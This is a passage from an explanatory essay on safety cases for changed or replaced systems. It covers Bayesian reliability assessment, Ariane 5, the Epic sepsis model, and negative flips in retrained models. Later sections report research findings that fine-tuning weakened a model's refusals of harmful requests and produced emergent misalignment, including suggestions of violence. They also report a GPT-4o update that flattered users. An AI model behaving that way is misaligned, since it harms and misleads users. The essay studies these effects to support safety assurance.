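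Engineers can be fairly sure which demands are hard when the difficulty is physical, as when a camera gathers less light at night. Faults in software design are less predictable. Certain demands may have tended to expose more faults in earlier systems, but this program's fault may lie among the easy ones. In that case, Salako and colleagues conclude, the argument shows only that the pfd *expected* in use is no higher than the pfd expected in the test. They add that a defect in the software that generates the test could change the demands within a type without anyone noticing.

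A test can also be severe in the wrong respect. Ladkin's sensors had survived 500°C many times, but this was weaker evidence for a hot plant than it appears. A restart had cleared the memory each time, so the sensors had never been exposed to the repeated errors that caused the failures.

### Analysing the change

Engineers can't use any of these calculations if they have no failure rates or can't list the types of demand. They can instead start from the existing safety case and identify which parts the new setting affects. Fenelon, Kelly and McDermid, of the University of York, proposed this in the mid-1990s in *Safety Cases for Software Application Reuse*.

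Engineers first identify which claims in the safety case the change directly affects. If all of those claims still hold, the change is benign, and the engineers add a short argument to justify that conclusion. If one is in doubt, the change is a challenge, and they must respond with more evidence, a new operating procedure or a modification to the system. They then analyse that response in the same way. The analysis stops wherever a claim still holds, because the claims it supports are unaffected.

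Fenelon and colleagues tried the method on the reactor shutdown system at Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station. One change reduced the difference the system would tolerate between its temperature readings. This could only cause more shutdowns, so it was benign for safety. Another change raised the temperature at which the system shut the reactor down. This was a challenge because nobody had experience of running the reactor between the old limit and the new one.

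They could not say when a change, or a series of changes, stops being small. They expected the method to break down when a change conflicted with an unstated assumption, which might happen with the first change or not even after several hundred.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

Such a conflict destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran software from the successful Ariane 4, including a function that aligned the guidance platform before lift-off. The function kept running for part of the flight to suit an Ariane 4 launch sequence, but it did nothing useful on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

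The function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that could not hold values above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the guidance unit shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had already failed in the same way. The main computer then processed an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they could go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, began to break up and destroyed itself.

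Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as a small change in operational profile with catastrophic results. The change was small only when the flights are compared as a whole, since both rockets took off and climbed towards orbit in much the same way. But for the one number that mattered, Ariane 5 placed a type of demand on the software that Ariane 4 never had, and the software failed on it every time. Ariane 4's record could not have put an upper limit on this risk, however many times it had flown.

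The official inquiry, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, found that engineers had identified seven numbers that could overflow in this way. They protected four and left three unprotected, because those three would stay well within range on Ariane 4's trajectory. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, but they did not record it in the source code, and the specification for Ariane 5's guidance unit did not include the new trajectory. Anyone comparing the two rockets would have had to know about the assumption to see that the new trajectory broke it.

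Ferrell and Ferrell conclude that the developers should have stopped the function at lift-off or thoroughly analysed the differences in flight operations and in the range of each value. The inquiry found that engineers could have exposed the failure on the ground by feeding the guidance unit simulated data from the new trajectory. This test would have worked even if they hadn't known about the assumption.

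### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had similar trouble with a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their hospital. They measured the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan test found 0.63. At a typical alert threshold, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

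A different proportion of sepsis cases cannot explain this drop. The measure compares the score of a patient who has sepsis with that of one who does not, so it does not depend on how common sepsis is, as long as the model scores each group as before. The drop must therefore come from different patients within each group, different scores for the same kind of patient, or a different definition of sepsis. The definitions did differ, since Epic had relied partly on billing codes and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Some of the drop may reflect the different definition rather than a harder setting, and Wong's figures do not separate the two.

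A later Michigan study, published by Fahad Kamran and colleagues in 2024, suggests another cause. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the study counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Doctors' habits vary between hospitals, and weighting the old results by the new hospital's mix of patients would not correct for those differences. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it, which makes it a different model at each hospital.

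More recent work suggests that the direction of a move matters. In a 2025 study of models that predict deaths in hospital, Vallijah Subasri and colleagues used data from about 143,000 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found harmful shifts in the data when they moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not the reverse. One plausible reason is that academic hospitals see a wider range of complicated cases as well as most of the ordinary ones. The same pattern appeared in the satellite images from California. A hospital considering another's model should therefore test it first on the kinds of patients that the other hospital rarely saw.

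## A new system believed to be no worse than the old one

When a developer replaces a system instead of reusing it unchanged, the usual claim is that the new system is at least as good as the old one. Nuclear operators rely on this claim when they replace a reactor's shutdown system with a newer one built to the same requirements, and US medical-device clearance and French railway law contain similar tests. Nobody can be certain that the claim is true before the new system has run. Researchers at City, University of London, therefore use "confidence in improvement", which is the probability, given the evidence, that the new system is no worse than the old one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much an assessor can claim from a given level of this confidence.

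### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference uses what engineers knew before the test, which the 3/p rule from the first section ignores. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible pfd. After the test, the assessor multiplies each probability by the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced the observed results, then rescales the products so they add up to one.

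Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The system would have about a 90% chance of handling 1,000 demands without a failure if it had the lower pfd, and about a 37% chance if it had the higher one. Multiplying these chances by the initial probabilities of the two pfds gives about 0.814 and 0.037, so 1,000 demands without a failure would raise the probability of the lower pfd from 90% to about 96%.

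A real system's pfd can take any value between 0 and 1, so a full prior has to give a probability to every range of values. Engineers often choose a mathematically convenient curve for this prior. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions. These would do little harm with plentiful data, but a test with no failures contains too little information to override the curve, so the conclusion depends heavily on its shape.

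Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only what the evidence supports instead of choosing a curve. For example, the assessor might state 90% confidence that the pfd is no higher than one in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer to the assessor's question, so the assessor can rely on that answer whichever of them is right.

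If the question is whether the pfd is below one in 1,000, the most pessimistic prior is the one in the example above, with 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and 10% at one in 1,000. A system with a pfd below one in 10,000 would be more likely to pass the test, which would raise the final confidence. Confidence would also rise if the 10% were placed above one in 1,000, because a clean test is stronger evidence against a less reliable system. The assessor can therefore claim at least 96% confidence after 1,000 failure-free demands without assuming anything about the shape of the prior.

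The starting figure of 90% still needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating it from the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as their developers intended, and then lowering it somewhat in case the comparison is imperfect.

### What confidence in improvement supports

Suppose the old shutdown system's pfd is known to be p_A, and confidence in improvement is c. With probability c, the new pfd is at most p_A. Otherwise nothing limits it, and the cautious assumption is that the new system fails every time. The expected pfd, which is the chance of failure on the next demand, can then be as high as

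c × p_A + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − p_A)c.

With p_A = 0.001 and c = 0.9, this comes to 0.1009. An assessor who is 90% sure that the new system is no worse than the old one may have to accept an expected pfd about 100 times p_A. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the new system is worse, since the assessor hasn't said how much worse it might be.

Even a short test helps a lot, because a system that fails every time cannot pass it. Littlewood and colleagues also consider the more realistic case in which the assessor is only 99% confident that the old pfd is 0.001 or better. The table gives their worst cases for 90% confidence in improvement. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 50% chance that the old system has no faults.

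| Failure-free tests of the new system | Highest expected pfd | Highest expected pfd if the old system has a 50% chance of being fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.110 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00004 |

The figure of 0.00104 can be checked by hand. The assessor is 90% confident in the improvement and has 1% doubt about the old system, so there is at least an 89% chance that the old pfd is 0.001 or better and the new one is no worse. The most pessimistic prior puts this 89% at exactly 0.001 and the other 11% at about 0.002. After 1,000 tests without failure, a pfd of about 0.002 raises the average most, because a system with a much higher pfd would probably have failed a test and one with a pfd closer to 0.001 would barely change the average. The tests reduce the 11% to about 4%, which gives an average of 0.00104.

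In the middle column, further testing never brings the figure below 0.001. The assessor has said that the old system's pfd is probably no higher than 0.001 and that the new system is probably no worse. Both statements hold if both pfds are exactly 0.001, so neither gives any definite probability to a lower value. A system with a pfd of 0.001 would have almost no chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure, but every other value in the pessimistic prior is higher and makes that even less likely. As failure-free tests accumulate, the figure therefore approaches 0.001.

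A large enough probability that the old system is fault-free removes this floor. If that probability is 50%, and the 10% chance that the new system is worse falls entirely within those cases, there is still a 40% chance that the old system is fault-free and the new one is no worse. The new system would then have to be fault-free too, since a pfd cannot be below zero. As the new system passes more tests, this becomes more likely and its expected pfd falls towards zero. The probability that the old system is fault-free must exceed the chance that the new one is worse, because otherwise the new system could be worse in every case where the old one is fault-free.

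An assessor with a lot of data about the old system can also lower the floor without claiming that the old system might be perfect. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues use a full distribution for the old system's pfd, with an average of about 0.001. With 90% confidence in improvement, the floor drops to about 0.0001, and there is a 10% chance that the old system's pfd is below that value.

Perfection is plausible for a simple shutdown system whose code engineers have analysed line by line, but much less so for a pedestrian detector, which everyone expects to miss someone eventually. Developers of learned components will therefore usually need detailed knowledge of how good the old system was, because a statement that it was "at least this good" will leave the floor in place.

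### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose an assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to use the distribution for the old system's pfd unchanged as the prior for the new system's and then update it with the new system's test results, even though this seems cautious.

A small example shows why the shortcut is optimistic. Suppose the old system's pfd is equally likely to be 0.00001 or 0.001. Before any tests, the shortcut and the conservative method both give the new system an expected pfd of about 0.0005. The new system then passes 10,000 tests. A system with a pfd of 0.001 would almost never pass them all, so under the shortcut that value becomes very unlikely and the expected pfd falls to about 0.00001.

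But the assessor's belief also allows the new pfd to lie between the two old values. If the old pfd is one in 1,000, for example, the new one could be about 0.00014. That is higher than the better old value, but low enough that the system would pass 10,000 tests about a quarter of the time. Including this possibility raises the expected pfd to about 0.000038, nearly four times the figure the shortcut gives.

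The same thing happens with smooth distributions. In an example where Littlewood and colleagues assume complete confidence in improvement, the worst-case expected pfd after 100,000 failure-free tests is 0.000026, while the shortcut would give about 0.000009.

Nuclear assessors sometimes use a more elaborate method that treats the old and new systems as random draws from one population of similar systems. Littlewood and colleagues object that the assessor has to state a prior for the unknown population, which is harder than stating one for a single system. They also argue that software systems from different plants or industries are often too different to count as one population.

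### The vehicle example

Salako and colleagues apply the method to an autonomous vehicle. The required standard is no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States, and the assessor wants to be 95% confident that the vehicle meets it. The developers aimed for a rate 100 times lower, one per 10 billion miles, and the assessor is 90% confident that they achieved this engineering goal. No vehicle can have a rate below one per 10^15 miles, because tyres and other hardware occasionally fail.

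The 3/p rule would require about 300 million failure-free miles. For a single vehicle, the 90% prior confidence cuts this to 75.5 million. Now suppose that this vehicle replaces an older one that has driven A miles without a fatality, that the assessor has the same 90% confidence in both vehicles, and that confidence in improvement is 95%. After B failure-free miles in the new vehicle, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is

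0.85 G / (0.85 G + 0.05 H + 0.05 K).

Each letter stands for the chance of seeing both records if a particular case is true:

- G = (1 − 10^−10)^(A + B): both vehicles only just meet the engineering goal.
- H = (1 − 10^−15)^A × (1 − 10^−8)^B: the old vehicle is nearly perfect, but the new one just misses the required standard.
- K = (1 − 10^−8)^(A + B): both vehicles just miss the required standard.

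Setting the result to 0.95 and solving for B gives the middle column of the table. The other two columns come from the same calculation for 80% and 99% confidence in improvement, using the formulas that Salako and colleagues derive for those cases.

| Old vehicle's failure-free miles | New miles needed, 80% confidence in improvement | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 87 million | 81 million | 77 million |
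| 75.5 million | 88 million | 51 million | 12 million |
| 460 million | 92 million | 17 million | none |
| 10 billion | 188 million | 112 million | none |

With 95% confidence in improvement, 75.5 million miles driven by the old vehicle reduce the driving required of the new one by about a third. With 460 million miles, the reduction is more than three quarters, the largest saving possible at this level of confidence. Those 460 million miles would be enough to establish the old vehicle's own safety with well over 99% confidence.

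In the first row, one mile of old evidence oddly raises the requirement above the 75.5 million miles for the new vehicle alone. The weights in the formula add up to only 0.95. The other 5% covers the case where the old vehicle has a fatal accident on every mile and the new one meets its goal. This case counts in the new vehicle's favour until the old vehicle's first safe mile rules it out.

If the assessor is 80% confident in improvement, the old vehicle's record never helps. The assessor then has 20% doubt about improvement but only 10% doubt that the new vehicle meets its goal. Every case in which the new vehicle is inadequate could therefore be one in which the old vehicle was excellent, and no number of good miles in the old vehicle is evidence against such a case. At 95% confidence, the doubt about improvement is 5%, so the old vehicle could have been excellent in only half of the cases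 in which the new one is inadequate. In the other half, both vehicles are inadequate, and the old vehicle's good record is strong evidence against that.

These figures also assume 90% prior confidence in the new vehicle. If the assessor has that confidence only in the old vehicle, and the old vehicle has driven 75.5 million miles, the new one must still drive about 79 million miles instead of 51 million.

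### When a longer record stops helping

In the middle column, the requirement rises from 17 million miles to 112 million as the old record grows from 460 million miles to 10 billion. Well before 10 billion miles, the old record has ruled out the case in which both vehicles are inadequate. Further miles still help distinguish an old vehicle that only just meets its goal from one that is nearly perfect, because the first has only about a 37% chance of driving 10 billion miles without a fatality, while the second is almost certain to do so.

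A longer clean record makes it more likely that the old vehicle was nearly perfect. In the pessimistic prior, a nearly perfect old vehicle always goes with an inadequate new one, so evidence that the old vehicle was nearly perfect lowers confidence in the new one. Beyond the number of old miles that minimizes the new miles required, every 99 extra old miles add about one new mile to the requirement. Beyond about 6.4 billion old miles, the manufacturer needs more new miles than if the old vehicle had never existed.

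Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this prior, and they agree that experience would rarely support it. But nothing the assessor has said excludes it. They say that an assessor who gets an absurd result may have left out something that the evidence supports, made a mistake in translating the evidence into probabilities, or arrived at an extreme version of something quite plausible. In the last case, the assessor has no right to dismiss the result just because it is unwelcome.

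For the vehicle, the first explanation seems most likely. An engineer who believes in the improvement usually believes in it whether the old vehicle was good or just adequate. If that belief holds at every level of the old vehicle's reliability, the old vehicle's success cannot reduce confidence in the improvement. Salako and colleagues analyzed a weaker version, in which the belief holds separately within each of three ranges of the old vehicle's reliability. Some of their results improve, but a long enough successful record for the old vehicle still raises the requirement. They left the full version for later work.

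### Where the confidence could come from

The best grounds for believing that a new system is no worse than the old one come from how it is built. Suppose a manufacturer keeps the old braking system and adds an independent monitor that can also apply the brakes. The combination misses a pedestrian only when both parts do, so its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is no higher than the old system's, whatever the two values are. Some doubt remains because the monitor might interfere with the original system. The argument also covers only missed braking. The monitor gives the car another way to brake for no reason, so confidence in improvement has to be worked out separately for each hazard.

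Repairing a known fault gives weaker grounds for believing that the new system is no worse, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious figure for confidence in that belief, since programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. A replacement part that meets its own specification more reliably than the old part can still make the whole system worse if that specification misdescribes what the system needs.

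A better development process is weaker evidence still. It gives reason to expect better systems in general, but the new system may be an unusually poor product of the better process, or the old one an unusually good product of the worse process. The second possibility matters especially when developers choose which predecessor to cite, because they will naturally pick the one with the cleanest record, and a system picked for its record is more likely than most to have been exceptional or lucky.

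One objection is that any figure for confidence in improvement is a guess. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has stated one, and they chose the numbers in their examples arbitrarily. They reply that developers who informally reuse old evidence already depend on such a figure, and that a reviewer can work backwards to find it. A manufacturer with 460 million miles on the old vehicle who wants to deploy the new one with no further driving needs confidence in improvement of about 96%. The reviewer can then ask for evidence that no more than about 4% of comparable replacements have turned out worse than the systems they replaced. By the 3/p rule, establishing this from history alone would take about 70 comparable replacements, none of them worse, and few manufacturers have made that many.

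How much the guess matters depends on the claim. For the shutdown system, lowering confidence in improvement from 90% to 50% raises the worst-case expected pfd after 1,000 failure-free tests only from 0.00104 to 0.00129. A rough figure is enough if an assessor wants to show that the new system is about as good as the old one and can run a reasonable number of tests. For the vehicle, the difference between 95% and 96% confidence can determine whether another 17 million miles of driving are needed. The figure matters most where direct testing is least feasible, which is also where developers most want to rely on the old system's record.

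Littlewood and colleagues prove that failure-free tests of the new system never reduce confidence that it is an improvement, and generally increase that confidence. Salako and colleagues warn that several formal versions of "probably no worse" may seem to fit the same evidence, even though some give much better results than others. They call choosing the version with the best result "an unethical and dangerous practice".

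### The price of caution

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much a conclusion can depend on the shape of a prior. They solved the problem for any number of ranges of probability of failure on demand (pfd), and asked how likely software is to handle its next demands correctly after a given test.

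They compared their method with a popular prior that treats every probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0 and 1 as equally likely. With that prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough for a 99% chance of handling the next 46 without failure. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of pfd, and found the worst prior consistent with them. The requirement rose to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, depending on where they set the boundaries between ranges. An assessor with good reasons for the full original prior may use the lower figure, but one who chose that prior for convenience would be skipping nearly nine tenths of the testing because of an unsupported assumption.

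Failures make the difference more serious. A single failure raises the requirement to 9,229 demands with the flat prior, and to between 52,000 and 63,000 with the conservative method. With some statements of belief, no amount of further testing can establish the claim after one failure. The failure proves that the software is not fault-free, which eliminates any probability that the pessimistic prior placed at zero. The claim can then be established only if the assessor gave some definite probability to pfds that are above zero but still low enough for the claim. For a 99% chance of handling 46 demands, the pfd must be below about one in 4,600.

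Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that this looks excessive for software that has handled nearly every demand correctly. They answer that the method is only as pessimistic as the stated beliefs allow, so the remedy is to gather better evidence before the test. They also draw on earlier work to argue against the common practice of repairing the fault and restarting the count from zero. It is more cautious to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation and assume that the repair made no difference.

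### Tests that are not independent

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this assumption. Their model has two unknowns, the pfd and the probability that a run fails if the previous one failed. If the second is higher than the pfd, the runs are positively correlated, and failures and successes both tend to cluster.

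In the extreme case, every run has the same result as the first. A system with a pfd of one in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about its reliability. Something similar can occur in practice when every test demand happens to be easy, or when the software that checks the answers cannot recognise a failure.

Even slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can eventually make further failure-free tests lower confidence. Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a pfd is at most one in 100,000, wants to show that it is below one in 10,000, and sees a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. In the worst case the model allows, confidence rises to about 85% after 10,000 failure-free tests and 90% after 30,000, then falls to 85% after 100,000 and 9% after 500,000. After 500,000 tests, a system that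 fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed, while a worse system whose tests are perfectly correlated would still be passing.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show how sensitive the result can be to the assumption that test runs are independent. In one example with 100,000 failure-free runs, an assessor who assumes independence can be 99% confident that the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 0.000047. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% probability to the runs being positively correlated, that limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Allowing for negative correlation, where failures tend to be followed by successes, makes hardly any difference when no failures occur.

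As before, a chance that the system is fault-free prevents the collapse in confidence, because a fault-free system passes tests of any length. Confidence then levels off below certainty, since an unbroken run of successes could come from either a perfect system or perfectly correlated tests. More surprisingly, a few isolated failures can also help. They show that the tests can produce both results, so a long run of successes afterwards becomes convincing again. However, the test must then be much longer, and each further failure lengthens it considerably.

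Developers should not stop testing early, but after a very long run without failures, an assessor should put some effort into checking whether the tests could have revealed a failure at all. For example, the engineers might plant a known fault and see whether the test software reports it. The same check applies to an old system's record, which is usually far longer than any test of the new one and was not designed as an experiment.

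Old records may also lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor whose log records failures without distinguishing needless interventions from missed ones. They find that claims based on such logs can be dangerously optimistic even when the assessor tries to interpret the logs cautiously. Recovering the missing detail can be laborious, because a safe outcome does not show that an intervention was necessary. If a car brakes and nobody is hurt, analysts have to reconstruct from the sensor recordings what would have happened if it had carried on, including how other drivers might have reacted.

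## Retrained and updated models

Developers usually train an existing learned model further, or build a slightly larger version from nearly the same data, rather than replace it with an unrelated one. The known differences then look minor, but experiments show that a small change to a model often causes more than a small change in its behaviour. The fifth premise, that the known differences do not raise the risk, therefore still needs to be argued for.

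### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, counted negative flips on ImageNet, a standard test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They compared two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the photographs. Yan and colleagues estimate that switching from one to the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of photographs without changing the accuracy.

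A real upgrade has the same problem. Replacing a small network with a larger one of similar design reduced the error rate from 30.2% to 25.9%. About 9.3% of the photographs went from wrong to right and 4.9% went from right to wrong, so the new network added roughly one error for every two it removed. Starting the new network's training from the old one's parameters did not prevent negative flips either.

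A new model can have negative flips and still fail less often overall. But a safety case usually relies on more than the overall failure rate. If a new pedestrian detector misses fewer people overall but more children, the risk may have risen. The rest of the car may also have been designed around the old detector's failures. Suppose engineers added a radar because the old detector missed people in fog. If the new detector instead misses people standing beside parked vans, where the radar also performs poorly, the car has lost some of its protection. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that accuracy can also improve while resistance to deliberately altered inputs gets worse.

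Language models show the same pattern, with much larger numbers on some tests. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions within four families of small open models. The table shows some of its results.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Earlier correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics | +3.1 | 2.6% |
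| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | Programming | +18.3 | 25.4% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Multiple-choice questions | +8.2 | 27.4% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Multiple-choice questions | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to Mistral 0.3 | Competition mathematics | +1.8 | 55.2% |

Some of these losses are less alarming than they look, because the older models answered well under half of the multiple-choice questions correctly and some of their right answers were probably lucky guesses that no successor would repeat. Most of the flips on those questions were in answers the old model had little confidence in. On the programming test in the table, however, the old model's confidence was not much better than chance at predicting which answers would flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) adds that even confident answers can flip, for example when a model has learned a misleading correlation.

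Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest tenth of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three trials they reported had a clear net gain in accuracy, of 1.8 percentage points. The old model fixed some flips but also gave wrong answers to some requests that the new model would have answered correctly.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a small set of examples for a particular job. It can weaken safety behaviour that the developer deliberately trained. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a chat version of Llama 2 on a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to about 16%, although nobody had tried to make it less safe. A company that adapts a model for customer service therefore can't assume that the adapted model will still refuse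 the harmful requests that the original refused.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model went on to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including suggestions of violence as a way to make money. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The rate of harmful answers also depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions the researchers had selected and 6% on 48 they had fixed in advance.

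Later work has reproduced the effect with other models and training data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen data sets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. Their score divides the rise in bad behaviour by the largest possible rise. A model that goes from 20% to 60% scores 0.5, because it rose by 40 of a possible 80 points. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to model size. A developer who has fine-tuned one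 model without harm therefore has little reason to expect the same data to be harmless on another.

The highest score may be partly misleading, because Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, and some of its answers may have been incompetent rather than malign. Qwen3.8 may have scored lowest simply because it changed less, as the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual design. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between training runs.

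Their results also show that a developer who only repeats an earlier test can easily miss the change. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but it increased discrimination, with a score of 0.18. Fine-tuning on incorrect mathematics also produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but the models scored 0.31 for deception.

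Nadaf looked for the cause inside one model, Qwen2.5-14B. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after describing the speaker as reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Before any harmful training, the differences were already similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the original model, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

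If other models work this way, a little training can have broad effects because it strengthens something the model already contains. The number of changed parameters would then be almost useless for predicting how much the behaviour will change. But this evidence comes from one medium-sized model, and blocking the pattern also removed the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. Betley's contrast between insecure and educational code also did not appear in Nadaf's model, where the educational code led to at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure code.

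Some of the changes caused by retraining may be predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers could use such predictions to choose which questions to retest first, but the predictions would not justify skipping the rest.

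### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

In a longer account, OpenAI explained that its own evaluations of the update generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model in a comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) considered this the biggest mistake, because OpenAI had put automated tests and user comparisons ahead of its testers' judgement.

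OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, and good results on its other evaluations provided little evidence about it. The user comparison was misleading because people tend to like flattery, so the sycophancy that made a model unacceptable could also improve its results.

The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The removal of the interlocks from the Therac-25 was similar. In both cases, the earlier version's good record depended on a safeguard that the developers weakened or removed without asking what it had been preventing. If a safety case had attributed the old model's acceptable behaviour to the main training signal, reviewers would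 have had reason to test for sycophancy as soon as anyone proposed weakening that signal.

### How much usually persists

Most updates leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged. Even in the ImageNet upgrade, negative flips were only about 27% as common as they would have been if the two networks' errors had been unrelated. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the same prompts with good answers in place of bad ones, and the eight kinds of bad behaviour hardly increased. Further training therefore does not necessarily make a model misbehave, and its effect depends heavily on the content of the training data.

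The size of the update also seems to matter. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive commercial and open models the same prompt and had them grade how well passages answered search queries. Only 2.3% of the grades went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, nearly half of the grades the older GPT model had got right. (The paper describes these percentages as shares of the earlier correct grades, but its accuracy results fit only if the percentages are shares of all grades.) The prompt mattered too. When the models instead worked through a detailed list of questions about each passage, only 11.5% of the grades went from right to wrong in the GPT update, but most smaller updates turned more right grades wrong than with the first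 prompt.

A developer can also train a new model to behave like the old one. Yan and colleagues penalised a new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with an extra penalty where the old one had been right. When both networks had the same design, the share of photographs that the old network classified correctly and the new one got wrong (negative flips) fell from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the new network's error rate rose by only about 0.2 percentage points.

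How much persistence is enough depends on the claim. A new model's failures are the old model's failures, minus those it corrects, plus its negative flips. Its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is therefore at most

new pfd ≤ old pfd + rate of negative flips.

A flip rate of 2.3% may be acceptable for a search engine, but for a braking system with a pfd of one in 10,000, it means the new pfd could be more than 200 times higher. To keep the new pfd below two in 10,000, the developer would have to show a flip rate below one in 10,000, which by the 3/p rule takes 30,000 comparisons without a flip. General evidence that updates preserve behaviour is far too imprecise to establish such a low rate. The developer needs to know which parts of the old evidence still apply to the update.

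### Transfer assurance

Current practice is to assess a retrained model from the beginning. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less laborious process, in which developers keep parts of an AMLAS safety case fixed and reassess the rest. The idea comes from transfer learning, where developers freeze most of a network's layers and retrain only the others.

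The process starts during the original development, when developers ask what could make each assumption in the safety case false and, where possible, build monitors to detect it. For example, if a speech recogniser's safety case assumes adult voices, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. Some monitors can check the system's output against general knowledge of its surroundings. A car that reads a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway has probably misread the sign.

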